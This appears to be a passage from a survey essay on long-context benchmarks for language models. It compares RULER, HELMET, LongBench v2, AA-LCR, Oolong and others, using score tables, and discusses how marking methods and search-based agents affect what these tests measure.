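Failing PredicateLongBench doesn't necessarily show that a model can't reason. A seven-year-old can tell whether two words are in alphabetical order but would probably get bored and fail the test, and nobody would conclude that the child can't reason. The same objection applies in some form to most of these tests, because each step is easy and models fail because there are so many steps.

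The table gives rough estimates of each task's scope and reasoning depth, which help to show how far the objection goes.

| Task | Scope | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|
| Latent list | Potentially every command | Up to one step per command |
| MRCR | Up to eight requests and one reply | About two |
| Graphwalks, breadth-first | All links near the starting node | One for each step away from it |
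| GSM-∞ | The sentences behind the answer, among noise | Up to the number of operations |
| Oolong, synthetic | Nearly every entry | Two or three |
| PredicateLongBench, run of five | Five words | About two |
| PredicateLongBench, longest run | Every word | About three |

Oolong and the longest-run task need the whole input but very little reasoning about it. The classification experiment supports this, since Oolong remained almost as hard when the models only had to select and count. The basic alphabetical task is a needle task with an unlabeled needle. It doesn't strictly need the whole input, because five words are enough to confirm the answer.

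GSM-∞ more plausibly measures reasoning, because it shows how accuracy changes as the chain of steps gets longer and as added noise lengthens the text. Latent list and Graphwalks also make later steps depend on earlier ones. But all three tests repeat a few simple operations, and none requires an inference like the one in the lease.

Scanning does matter for such work. A lease with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs of clauses, any of which might conflict. A lawyer narrows these down by subject, but still has to read the whole document and keep earlier clauses in mind. A model that loses its place after a few thousand easy comparisons probably won't be thorough with difficult ones. Low scores on these tests are therefore a reason for caution about a model's thoroughness, though high scores are little evidence of good judgement.

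### Using a program instead

A few lines of code could do most of these tasks, such as finding the longest alphabetical run in a fraction of a second, searching a graph, or carrying out every command in a latent list. Anyone who needed the answer would write that code or ask a model to write it. Testing whether a language model can do these tasks by reading therefore seems to measure how well it works without a tool it would normally use.

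Bertsch and colleagues consider the objection that a program could solve Oolong by asking a model to classify each message separately and then adding up the results. They reply that the same method would solve a needle test, by asking about one sentence at a time, and that most people upload a file and ask a short question, rarely dividing the task into parts.

That describes users well enough, but a model with access to code can also divide the task itself, unprompted. To do so, it has to recognise that a question calls for a program. The tests in this group mostly don't measure that skill, because they give the model only the text. Their results apply most directly to models without tools. Like RULER, the tests are also useful to engineers who want to know what a model can do in its own context window.

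The objection is weaker when no program can identify what should be counted. In the *Critical Role* transcripts, a player may announce a spell, argue about the rules for several minutes and then take it back. Counting the word "cast" would give the wrong number, and splitting the transcript into short pieces could separate the announcement from the retraction. On questions about a single episode, GPT-5 scored about 59%, and giving the model a list of the game's spells and types of dice roll raised its score only to 62%.

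## Whether synthetic scores predict work on real documents

Hsieh and colleagues could not check whether RULER's synthetic tasks are good proxies for real work, because they lacked realistic long-context tasks that were easy to score. They therefore advise against preferring RULER to tests such as NoCha.

NoCha consists of paired claims about recently published novels, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data, as are essays about them. People who had read each book wrote a true claim and a false one that differs in some detail. In an invented pair, Ines burns the letters before her brother comes home in one claim and afterwards in the other. The model gets the whole novel and judges each claim separately. It earns credit only if it is right about both, so random guessing scores 25%, and a model that accepts anything plausible scores zero.

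A test made of claims about novels is easy to mark, but someone has to read a novel before writing each set of claims. RULER's program generates thousands of questions at almost no cost. If RULER ranked models in the same order as the tests written by human readers, developers could mostly ignore doubts about whether its synthetic tasks represent real ones.

### HELMET's seven categories

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores on synthetic tests with their performance on real documents, a comparison that Hsieh and colleagues could not make. The researchers, from Princeton University and Intel, tested 59 models at five input lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

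| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Find needles in three of RULER's harder needle tasks, or look up an identifier in a long list of pairs |
| RAG questions | Answer factual questions from a large number of Wikipedia passages |
| Citations | Write a longer answer and cite the supporting passages after each sentence |
| Re-ranking | Pick the ten passages most relevant to a search query and put them in order |
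| Many-shot learning | Learn to sort short texts into categories from a large number of examples |
| Long-document questions | Answer questions about novels and film scripts |
| Summaries | Summarise novels or the documents of a lawsuit |

Yen and colleagues treat the last six categories as real-world tasks, which somewhat overstates their realism, because only the last two use documents that were long to begin with. The RAG tasks place the right passage among others, as RULER's question-answering tasks do, but a search program picks the other passages for their resemblance to the question, while RULER picks them at random. In the many-shot learning tasks, the researchers replaced the label names with numbers so that models had to rely on the examples.

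### Which scores predicted which tasks

To compare the categories, Yen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the correlations for 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens.

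| Predictor | Many-shot learning | Citations | Re-ranking | Long-document questions | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle in essays | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RULER, needle among distractors | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| RULER, several values for one key | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RULER, average of all tasks | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
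| HELMET's synthetic recall | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| HELMET's RAG questions | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The single-needle test was the worst predictor, lowest or tied for lowest in every column. Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on it, so it could hardly rank them. Adding distractors spread the scores out and made the needle test more informative.

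Yen and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks are poor predictors of real-world performance. That is clearly right for many-shot learning, but "poor" seems too harsh for summaries and re-ranking, where the correlation is fairly high, at about 0.85.

In the summaries column, the needle among distractors predicted scores slightly better than RULER's full average did (0.87 against 0.83), even though the full average includes the word-counting tasks that were supposed to represent summarising. The gap is small, since with 35 models the 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and the comparison doesn't isolate word counting. Still, it gives no sign that word counting adds anything a hard needle test lacks.

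A model's score on finding a number in a long text probably predicts the quality of its summaries because some of the models barely worked at 128,000 tokens. Mistral-Nemo, for example, scored 14.6% on synthetic recall, 0.5% on citations and zero on re-ranking. Models like this rank near the bottom on almost any test, which raises the correlation between any two tests. RULER would be less helpful than the table suggests to a developer choosing among models that all work at this length.

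### Models with similar recall

HELMET's individual scores show more clearly than the correlations what retrieval tasks don't measure. The table gives percentage scores for four models at 128,000 tokens. ProLong is a small open-weight model.

| Model | Recall | RAG | Citations | Re-ranking | Long documents | Summaries | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 70.2 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 43.2 | 86.3 |
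| ProLong | 98.8 | 63.2 | 1.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 29.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 59.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 43.2 | 27.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.7 | 56.2 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 56.3 | 31.6 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o and ProLong score almost the same on recall, but GPT-4o scores far higher on citations and re-ranking. ProLong scored 34.6% on citations with 8,000 tokens, so it could do the task, but not at this length.

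Low recall was much more informative. Of the 22 models in Yen and colleagues' main results, seven scored about 50% or less on synthetic recall, and none of those seven scored above 8% on citations or 25% on re-ranking. Many-shot learning was the exception. Ministral-8B scored 84.4% on it with a recall of only 12.8%, so a model can apparently learn a category from thousands of examples even if it can't reliably find a particular one.

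Yen and colleagues consider it a bad sign that RULER ranks the 8-billion-parameter Llama model above the 70-billion-parameter one, because larger models usually handle long inputs better. Yet their own recall and RAG categories put the two models in the same order, so RULER's ranking is misleading only if it is read as measuring more than retrieval. At 128,000 tokens, the small model did seem better at finding things, while the large one was better at re-ranking, long documents, summaries and citations.

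Their evidence against RULER also includes a strange score. The next table lists the six models they use to compare benchmarks, again at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3 | 62.7 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 30, so the correlation is only 0.14. More than half of that comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is last on RULER and second on HELMET. But Hsieh and colleagues had measured Gemini 1.5 Pro at 94.4% on RULER at this length. With that score in place of the 65.3% from Yen and colleagues' run, the correlation rises to 0.66. Gemini also found the plain needle only 45.3% of the time in that run, which suggests refusals, a different version of the model or a problem with the set-up.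 Six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

No independent ranking of long-context models exists to check the benchmarks against. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that there are no large human studies of these models and that running them would be prohibitively expensive, so they judge rankings partly by whether larger models place higher. HELMET therefore shows how well RULER predicts other benchmarks, but how well any of them predicts a lawyer's satisfaction with a lease review is still unknown.

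HELMET recommends that developers use its RAG questions for quick checks and a wide range of tasks for a full evaluation. The RAG questions are easy to run, they work with base models, and their distracting passages make them hard to saturate. As predictors, though, they beat RULER's average by just 0.03. Nearly all of that advantage comes from long-document questions and summaries, and they predict citation results worse than RULER does. The advice to test widely has better support, because some of the categories correlate weakly with each other. The correlation between citations and many-shot learning, for instance, is only 0.34.

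### Marking a long summary

Marking a summary is much harder than marking a number. For years, researchers mostly used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has c words, the reference has m and the model's summary has n, then

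ROUGE-L = 2c / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "The tenant may sublet after giving notice", which has seven words. The summary "The tenant may not sublet after giving notice" is wrong, but it shares all seven and adds one, so it scores 14/15, or 93%. A correct summary, "A renter can let the flat to someone else if the landlord is told first", shares only "the" and scores 2/22, or 9%.

In longer texts, such accidents tend to average out, and every summary ends up with a similar score. Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o score the summaries. It breaks the reference into separate claims, then checks what share of them the model's summary supports (recall). It also checks what share of the summary's sentences the reference supports (precision). The final score is the F1 of the two, as in Graphwalks, but a garbled or repetitive summary gets zero. If a fluent summary supports 12 of 20 claims,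 and the reference supports eight of its ten sentences, recall is 60%, precision is 80% and the score is 69%.

The two methods produce very different results for the same summaries. These results are for novels from InfiniteBench, a collection of tasks averaging about 200,000 tokens, with inputs cut to 128,000.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Claim-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0 | 34.5 |
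| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

A model with one billion parameters scores nearly as high as GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, although its summaries convey almost nothing of the plot according to the scores GPT-4o assigned as a grader. Mistral-7B's outputs included a sentence about the study of grammar, repeated hundreds of times, which GPT-4o scored zero but which would have earned 12.3 on ROUGE-L.

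Yen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marking against human judgement on ten summaries of novels and ten of lawsuits, with five claims per summary. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for recall was 0.76 on novels and 0.72 on lawsuits, and it was higher for precision. Most disagreements were about partly supported claims, where GPT-4o was more lenient than people when a summary left out a detail such as a judge's name.

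GPT-4o marks each summary against the reference without seeing the novel, so a true sentence about something the reference omits counts as unsupported. It also marks its own summaries and may score them too highly. The scores can't show how input length affects a model's performance either. GPT-4o's score on the novels rose from 13.6 at 8,000 tokens to 32.9 at 128,000, because the shorter inputs contain only the opening chapters while the reference covers the entire plot.

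### What a good summary can miss

Even when summaries are marked accurately, a good one isn't evidence of reasoning. Suppose the reference summary of a lease contains 20 claims, one of which is that clauses 12 and 88 conflict. A model reports both clauses accurately and covers everything else but misses the conflict. Its recall is 95% and its precision can be 100%, for a combined score of about 97%. It would score zero on a direct question about whether the two clauses are compatible.

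Whoever wrote the reference summary might have missed the conflict too, in which case the model would score 100%. Because a summary's writer chooses what to include, a model that can't work out whether a subtenant may move in can leave the matter out with little effect on its score, whereas it would have to give an answer if asked directly.

Models can take a similar shortcut with novels. The last chapter of a detective story usually reveals the murderer, so a model can name the murderer in a summary without following any of the clues. To work out whether the doctor could have been in the house when the first glass was poured, the model needs times and places from several chapters.

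Even a perfect test of summaries would leave most reasoning over details untested, so researchers who want to measure that reasoning have had to write questions.

### LongBench v2

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about real material, including single documents, sets of documents, long dialogues, tables and whole code repositories. To give an invented example, a question might supply the code of an accounting program and ask which of four changes would make it round invoices wrongly. Nearly 100 highly educated people from various professions wrote the questions, which then went through automatic and human review. The texts range from 8,000 to two million words, though most are under 128,000.

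Experts with a search function and 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right. Fifteen minutes is short for a text that may be longer than *War and Peace*, so this score doesn't show that the questions are beyond people. When the benchmark came out, the best model answering directly got 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, got 57.7%. The leaderboard's newest entries are from mid-2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 63.3%.

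The split by difficulty is more revealing than the total. Bai and colleagues call a question easy if a person answered it correctly within ten minutes, so people score 100% on the easy questions by definition. On the hard ones, the hurried experts scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the hard questions, at 56.1%, but scored only 75.0% on the easy ones. A second person would probably have missed some of the easy questions too.

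A few models have scores on both LongBench v2 and RULER. GLM4-9B, which ranked third of 17 models on RULER's average weighted toward long inputs, scored 30.8% on LongBench v2. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.4% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 36.2%, although the 70B model had the lowest RULER score of the three at 128,000 tokens. LongBench v2 has 503 questions, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that all three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, despite scoring 67% to 83% on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

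### AA-LCR and its successors

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that independently tests AI models, released AA-LCR ("long context reasoning") as an alternative to needle tests. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, each set about 100,000 tokens long. Company reports account for 63 of the questions, and the rest draw on legal documents, government consultations, academic papers and other material. No document states the answer outright. To take an invented example, a question might supply the annual reports of four retailers and ask which of them raised its dividend in the year its profit margin fell most. The model would have to calculate the margins, find the worst year for each company and then check whether the company raised its dividend that year.

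More than a dozen undergraduates wrote and checked the questions. They kept only questions that three weaker models, including GPT-4o mini, got wrong. Human testers typically answered 40% to 60% correctly on the first attempt, but they largely agreed with the official answers once they saw them, and at least one tester solved every question.

In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 led with 69%. Artificial Analysis inferred that simple retrieval tests "dramatically overestimate" what models can do with long inputs in practice. The scores alone don't establish this. The students had selected the questions for difficulty, and people did no better than o3, so models would have scored below 100% however well they handled length. Comparing these scores with scores on the same questions about short excerpts would have been more informative.

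Reasoning models didn't always score higher than other models. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, beat DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Total output for the test ranged from 22,000 tokens for Amazon's Nova Premier to 2.7 million for o3.

By November 2026 the top score had risen to 88.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led the next model by less than half a point, a negligible gap on a 100-question test. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from changes in grading, since Artificial Analysis (2026) updated how it grades several tests, including this one, and reported slightly higher scores overall.

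AA-LCR is now a legacy test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the company's main index of model ability without giving a reason in the announcement. Scores were probably too close to the maximum to leave much room for improvement. The company had dropped another test in September because it was saturated, and stressed that every test in the new index left plenty of room for progress. It also switched most of the index to private questions or answers.

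The index still includes a test of long documents, GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI. It has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of PDF files, and the best model passes 33% of the tasks. The pass rate understates how much of the work the model gets right. According to Artificial Analysis, there are 1,275 marking criteria, about 13 per task, and a model must meet all of a task's criteria to pass. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass about a third of the tasks.

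In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models answer 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurance reviewers read. To pass, an answer must be complete and not contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate in November 2026, at 43.9%.

The separate scores for completeness and accuracy suggest that models fail by leaving things out or by contradicting the record. GPT-6.2 Sol contradicted the record in only about 1% of its answers, but its pass rate was no higher than 41.7%, so more than half of its answers must have left something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest share of answers judged complete, at 64.8%, but only 41.7% passed. Roughly a quarter of its answers were therefore complete but contained a claim that contradicted the record. RULER's scoring ignores wrong additions, so it would count nearly all of those answers as correct.

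### What Stanford kept from RULER

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, September 2025) is a Stanford University leaderboard that combines tasks from existing benchmarks. It includes only two of RULER's 13 tasks, the question-answering ones. The leaderboard's other three tasks are answering multiple-choice questions about novels and summarizing novels, both from InfiniteBench, and OpenAI's version of MRCR.

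They looked for recent, relevant tests with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and they preferred tasks that the latest models hadn't saturated. They also point out that answering from a mixture of useful and useless passages resembles RAG, which companies use. RULER's needle tasks would have fit the preference for unsaturated tasks poorly, since good models had scored close to 100% on most of them since 2024. Word counting would have fit it better, so they probably left it out because they doubted its relevance.

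The choice fits HELMET's finding that RAG-like questions predict other tasks relatively well, although RULER's random passages are easier to rule out as irrelevant than HELMET's. The two tasks are also the part of RULER where models benefit most from facts memorized in training.

Mai and Attia score the novel summaries with ROUGE-L. HELMET, which they list among the available benchmarks, had already shown that ROUGE-L barely separates GPT-4o from a one-billion-parameter model on these same novels, so that column of the leaderboard is probably best ignored. The other columns need some caution too, because each is based on 100 questions, which gives a score of 50% a standard error of five points.

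### The case for synthetic tests

Realistic tests can make it hard to isolate the effect of length. On LongBench v2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.3% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words and 71.0% on longer ones. Bai and colleagues explain that the mix of tasks differs between the length groups, so the scores can't be compared. With RULER, a tester can give a model the same kind of question at 4,000 and at 128,000 tokens, so length is the most likely cause of any drop in score.

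The second difficulty is that a model may remember real documents from its training. InfiniteBench replaces the names of main characters so that models can't just recall the plots, and Yen and colleagues restricted one set of RAG questions to obscure subjects. Such precautions help, but they can fail, and recent texts don't stay new. NoCha's novels are no longer new to a model whose training data includes discussions of them, and a model released in late 2026 may have seen the company reports from 2023 and 2024 in AA-LCR. RULER's program, by contrast, can generate new numbers.

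Realistic tests can also measure the wrong thing. With InfiniteBench's original prompts, Llama-3.2-3B answered 2.2% of the multiple-choice questions about novels correctly, far below chance. After Yen and colleagues rewrote the prompts and added two worked examples, it scored 42.0%. The first score mostly reflected a failure to answer in the expected format. RULER is also sensitive to wording, but its prompts are short and its answers are single words or numbers, so such failures are easier to spot.

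RULER's marking is exact and doesn't change. A program that looks for "4071836" in an answer will give the same mark in ten years, with the same errors. Claim-based summary scores depend on GPT-4o, and a newer marker might be stricter about missing details, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

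## Solving long-context tests by search instead of reading

A person with one question about a 500-page report rarely reads all of it. They search for a likely word, read around each match and stop once they have the answer. If a model can pass a long-context test the same way, the test doesn't require it to work with the whole input, and a high score is weak evidence that it can.

Like Goldman and colleagues' objection, this one leaves RULER's needle scores intact as measures of retrieval by a model without tools.

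### Two simple retrieval systems

Zhou and colleagues, who built the GSM-∞ arithmetic problems, also tested how well plain retrieval works on existing benchmarks. They split each input into chunks, and a search program ranked the chunks by how close they were in meaning to the question. Llama-3.1-70B then answered from the top-ranked chunks, which totaled 2,048 tokens, about 3% of a 64,000-token input. In a second system, the model could write new queries for up to ten rounds, but it saw only the latest results and its own earlier writing.

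The table compares both systems with full reading on RULER at 64,000 tokens. The averages are calculated from the published task scores.

| RULER tasks | Full text | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven needle tasks | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Needles only, identifiers | 100 | 56.0 | 98.0 |
| Variable tracking | 100 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Common words | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Frequent words | 95.3 | 88.7 | 72.0 |
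| SQuAD questions | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA questions | 62.0 | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| All 13 tasks | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

The averages are close partly because Llama's common-words score with full reading fell from 95.2% at 32,000 tokens to 6.2% at 64,000. At 32,000 tokens, full reading averaged 95.0% and the retrieval systems about 85%, and the common-words task accounted for about seven points of that gap. Search therefore nearly matches reading on most of RULER, and word counting is the main exception.

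The frequent-words result fits the arithmetic of that task, since 3% of the text was enough to reach 88.7%. In variable tracking, the single search ran before the model had seen any assignments, so it can't have followed the chain. It still usually found the right lines, presumably because they stand out from the filler.

On LOFT, where the model mostly has to pick out relevant documents, the single search beat full reading on 10 of 12 datasets. On LongBench v2, full reading scored 30% and the two search methods scored 25% and 33%. All three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the near-tie is weak evidence that search works as well as reading. Search failed when the task was to count passages. On inputs above 8,000 tokens, full reading scored 32%, the single search 0% and the repeated searches 6%.

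Full reading did far better than either retrieval system on the GSM-∞ problems with 8,000 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise in those problems with random sentences or with commentary written by GPT-4o, retrieval did better than full reading. The arithmetic was unchanged, so full reading's advantage depended on noise that resembles the evidence.

Even this doesn't prove that the problems need a long context. The search program ranked text by meaning, whereas an exact search for "foxes in North Zoo" would find the sentence that defines that number. A model could then search for the quantities named in that sentence. Working backwards, it might need only a few lines at a time.

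### Documents kept as files

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave models that kind of search. The researchers, from NVIDIA, where RULER also originated, question whether models need long context windows at all.

Their program saves the documents as text files. The first message to the model contains the question, the file names and instructions, but none of the text. The model then issues one command at a time. It might use grep, a standard tool that prints every line containing a given pattern, then open the lines around a match. A single read returns at most 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, and the model is instructed to read only what it needs.

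The conversation keeps each command and its result until it reaches about 12,000 tokens. The model then writes a recap of its findings, failed attempts and plan. A new conversation starts with the question and this recap, and the files remain available. No conversation can exceed 16,000 tokens.

One LongBench v2 question requires translating a sentence from Kalamang, a language the model has to learn from a grammar of about a million characters. The model searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around one of the matches.

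The table gives results in per cent. The plain needle test had a 48,000-token limit, and the other rows are for the 16,000-token limit. Counting-Stars has 32 marked numbers scattered through a text, and LOONG has questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, full input | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, search |
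|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | 60.0 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 |
| RULER, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

Search was also much cheaper. At list prices, the RULER run with Opus cost $880 with full inputs and about $103 with search.

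Belcak and colleagues don't give scores for RULER's individual tasks, but Opus averaged 95.7%, so it must have scored at least 44% on common words even if it got perfect scores on the other 12 tasks. With no more than 16,000 tokens in view, it can't have read the whole list, so it presumably had a program count the words, which takes one line of code. Hsieh and colleagues designed the task to test a different ability.

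### Missing text in the full-input runs

Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and every RULER question in this study was longer than that. Belcak and colleagues state that the baseline received the entire input but do not explain how 256,000 or 500,000 tokens fit into the window.

On RULER, the full-input runs used 175.5 million input tokens for Opus and 176.9 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the researchers had shortened only Opus's inputs to fit its context window, its total would have been about half of GPT's. Either they shortened the inputs for both models or there is another explanation, such as access to a version of Opus with a larger window.

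Much of the BABILong text appears to have been missing from the full-input runs, so the models may not have received the facts they needed. The 550 questions come in five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens, so an even mix would average nearly 400,000. The full-input runs used only about 130,000 tokens per question, even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accepts more than a million.

The scores on the plain needle test are suspicious too. Opus scored exactly 60% and GPT exactly 80%, which is what they would get if Opus failed every question at two of the five lengths and GPT failed every question at one, though other patterns could produce the same scores. OpenAI had reported 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the harder eight-request MRCR test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) write in *Recursive Language Models* that the best models now reliably solve RULER's needle tasks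 beyond a million tokens.

The jump from 62.5% to 95.7% is therefore poor evidence that search beats reading. But the search scores don't depend on the baseline, and they show that a model can solve nearly all of RULER with 16,000 tokens in view. They are close to the 94.7% that NVIDIA reports for Nemotron 3 Ultra with a million tokens of input. Counting-Stars allows a fairer comparison because its longest inputs have 128,000 tokens, and full reading and search scored almost the same on it.

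### Whether the reasoning needs a long context

The gains on AA-LCR are harder to dismiss because its documents fit in Opus's window. But Opus wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question when it had the full text and about 3,000 when it searched. OpenAI's o3 wrote about 27,000 per question on the same test in 2025. Some of Opus's 19-point gain may therefore come from working through the problem at greater length. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one point, which could easily be chance on a test of 100 questions. The models also wrote very little on LOONG when they had the full input.

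The tie on LongBench v2 probably doesn't involve reading the full texts. Opus's baseline used only about 35,000 new input tokens per question, far too few for texts of this length. It also used roughly 520,000 tokens that it had already processed in earlier steps. The baseline therefore seems to have worked like a search agent without the 16,000-token limit.

*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. On 200 LongBench v2 questions, GPT-5 scored 61.0% when it read the text and 61.5% when it worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs to examine text files. For inputs above 200,000 tokens, the reading version read the text in overlapping windows and merged its answers, so even this comparison is only a rough test of full reading.

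Search may do so well on tests of reasoning because these tests, despite their names, mostly depend on finding text. Or the tests may require reasoning, but over so little text that a short context is enough.

In Belcak and colleagues' runs on LongBench v2 and LOONG, conversations grew little as documents got longer, so the models needed about as much text from a long document as from a short one. In LURCH, the median question depended on about 680 tokens of evidence. Finding the evidence is a large part of answering questions like these.

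But a model that has found four retailers' profits and dividends by searching still has to calculate the margins and compare the years. It can do this from a page of notes, and may do it better than from the full text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* found that small models reasoned worse with longer inputs even when the extra text was blank.

Results from programming support the same conclusion. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* found that successful attempts to fix bugs usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and attributed the success to splitting the work into short steps. Attempts with longer contexts failed more often, but harder bugs also require longer attempts, so context length may not have caused the failures.

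Developers can also train a model to read selectively. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to search a document, read a chunk, note the key facts and then delete the chunk from their context. On long-document questions, these models outscored standard ones by 5 to 12 percentage points on average while keeping a quarter as much text in context. The training examples came from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which may account for part of the gain.

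Belcak and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context, or prove that a short one is always enough. They also describe a case in which notes fail. An agent tosses a coin many times and must later report one particular toss, but its recaps no longer include the early results. They propose saving every result in a file and searching it, which works if the agent knows which toss to look up.

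They also appeal to Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine can compute anything computable while looking at a small amount of input at a time. That is true in principle, but it doesn't show how many steps the machine will need or how many mistakes a language model will make.

### When nearly every line matters

None of the long-input tests in that study resembles the hotel reviews, but Oolong does. Cao and colleagues tried several methods on Oolong. All the methods used GPT-5, and the recursive language model also called a smaller model.

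| Method | Synthetic lists | *Critical Role* transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text in windows | 59.2 | 22.5 |
| One search for ten passages | 45.5 | 13.4 |
| Repeated searches | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 | 23.1 |
| Coding agent | 71.8 | 33.7 |

Both kinds of search did worse than reading, as expected on a test where the answer depends on most of the input. The gap would probably be wider if full reading had been tested fairly. The synthetic lists averaged 536,000 tokens, so GPT-5 usually had to read them in windows that overlapped by 50,000 tokens, and it could easily count messages in the overlaps twice.

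The coding agent's success is a bigger problem for Oolong. In one question, the agent had to find the user with the most contradictions in a list of 1,772 sentence pairs. It wrote a program to search for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then checked the results and added more patterns. This method would miss the contradiction between "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed". But the agent only had to identify the top user, and errors spread evenly across users might not change who that was.

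*SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) uses a similar version of Oolong, in which a model typically runs 3 to 14 search and counting commands per question to explore the list. Scores from such versions measure programming and good guesswork as well as aggregation, even though answers are marked the same way.

### Reading everything in pieces

The recursive language model in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues and relies less on keywords. It stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only the variable's length and first few characters. The main model writes code to inspect parts of the text and can call another model on any part. A few lines of code can run these sub-calls in a loop to classify a thousand messages and add up the totals, so every message is read without any one context holding them all.

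Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. They used 50 Oolong questions and 20 of their own, called Oolong-Pairs, which ask for all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls that can make their own sub-calls, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

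On Oolong, code alone did worse than reading the full text, but code with sub-calls did 12 points better. The researchers observed that without sub-calls, a model has to fall back on keywords. The 12-point lead amounts to about six questions, so it could be chance, although Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder also gained 12 points.

GPT-5's near-zero score on Oolong-Pairs may reflect the length of the required answers rather than an inability to tell which entries belong together. A list of 500 entries has 124,750 pairs, and an answer may have to name many of them. Code can generate those pairs from a few hundred labels, while a model without code has to write them out token by token.

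Splitting up the reading can raise the price and lower accuracy. On Oolong, reading the full text cost an average of $0.14 per question, while the version with one level of sub-calls cost $0.43. Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48% to 26% when its sub-calls could make further sub-calls, partly because its programs often contained errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also warns of redundant sub-calls, long delays and sharp increases in token use.

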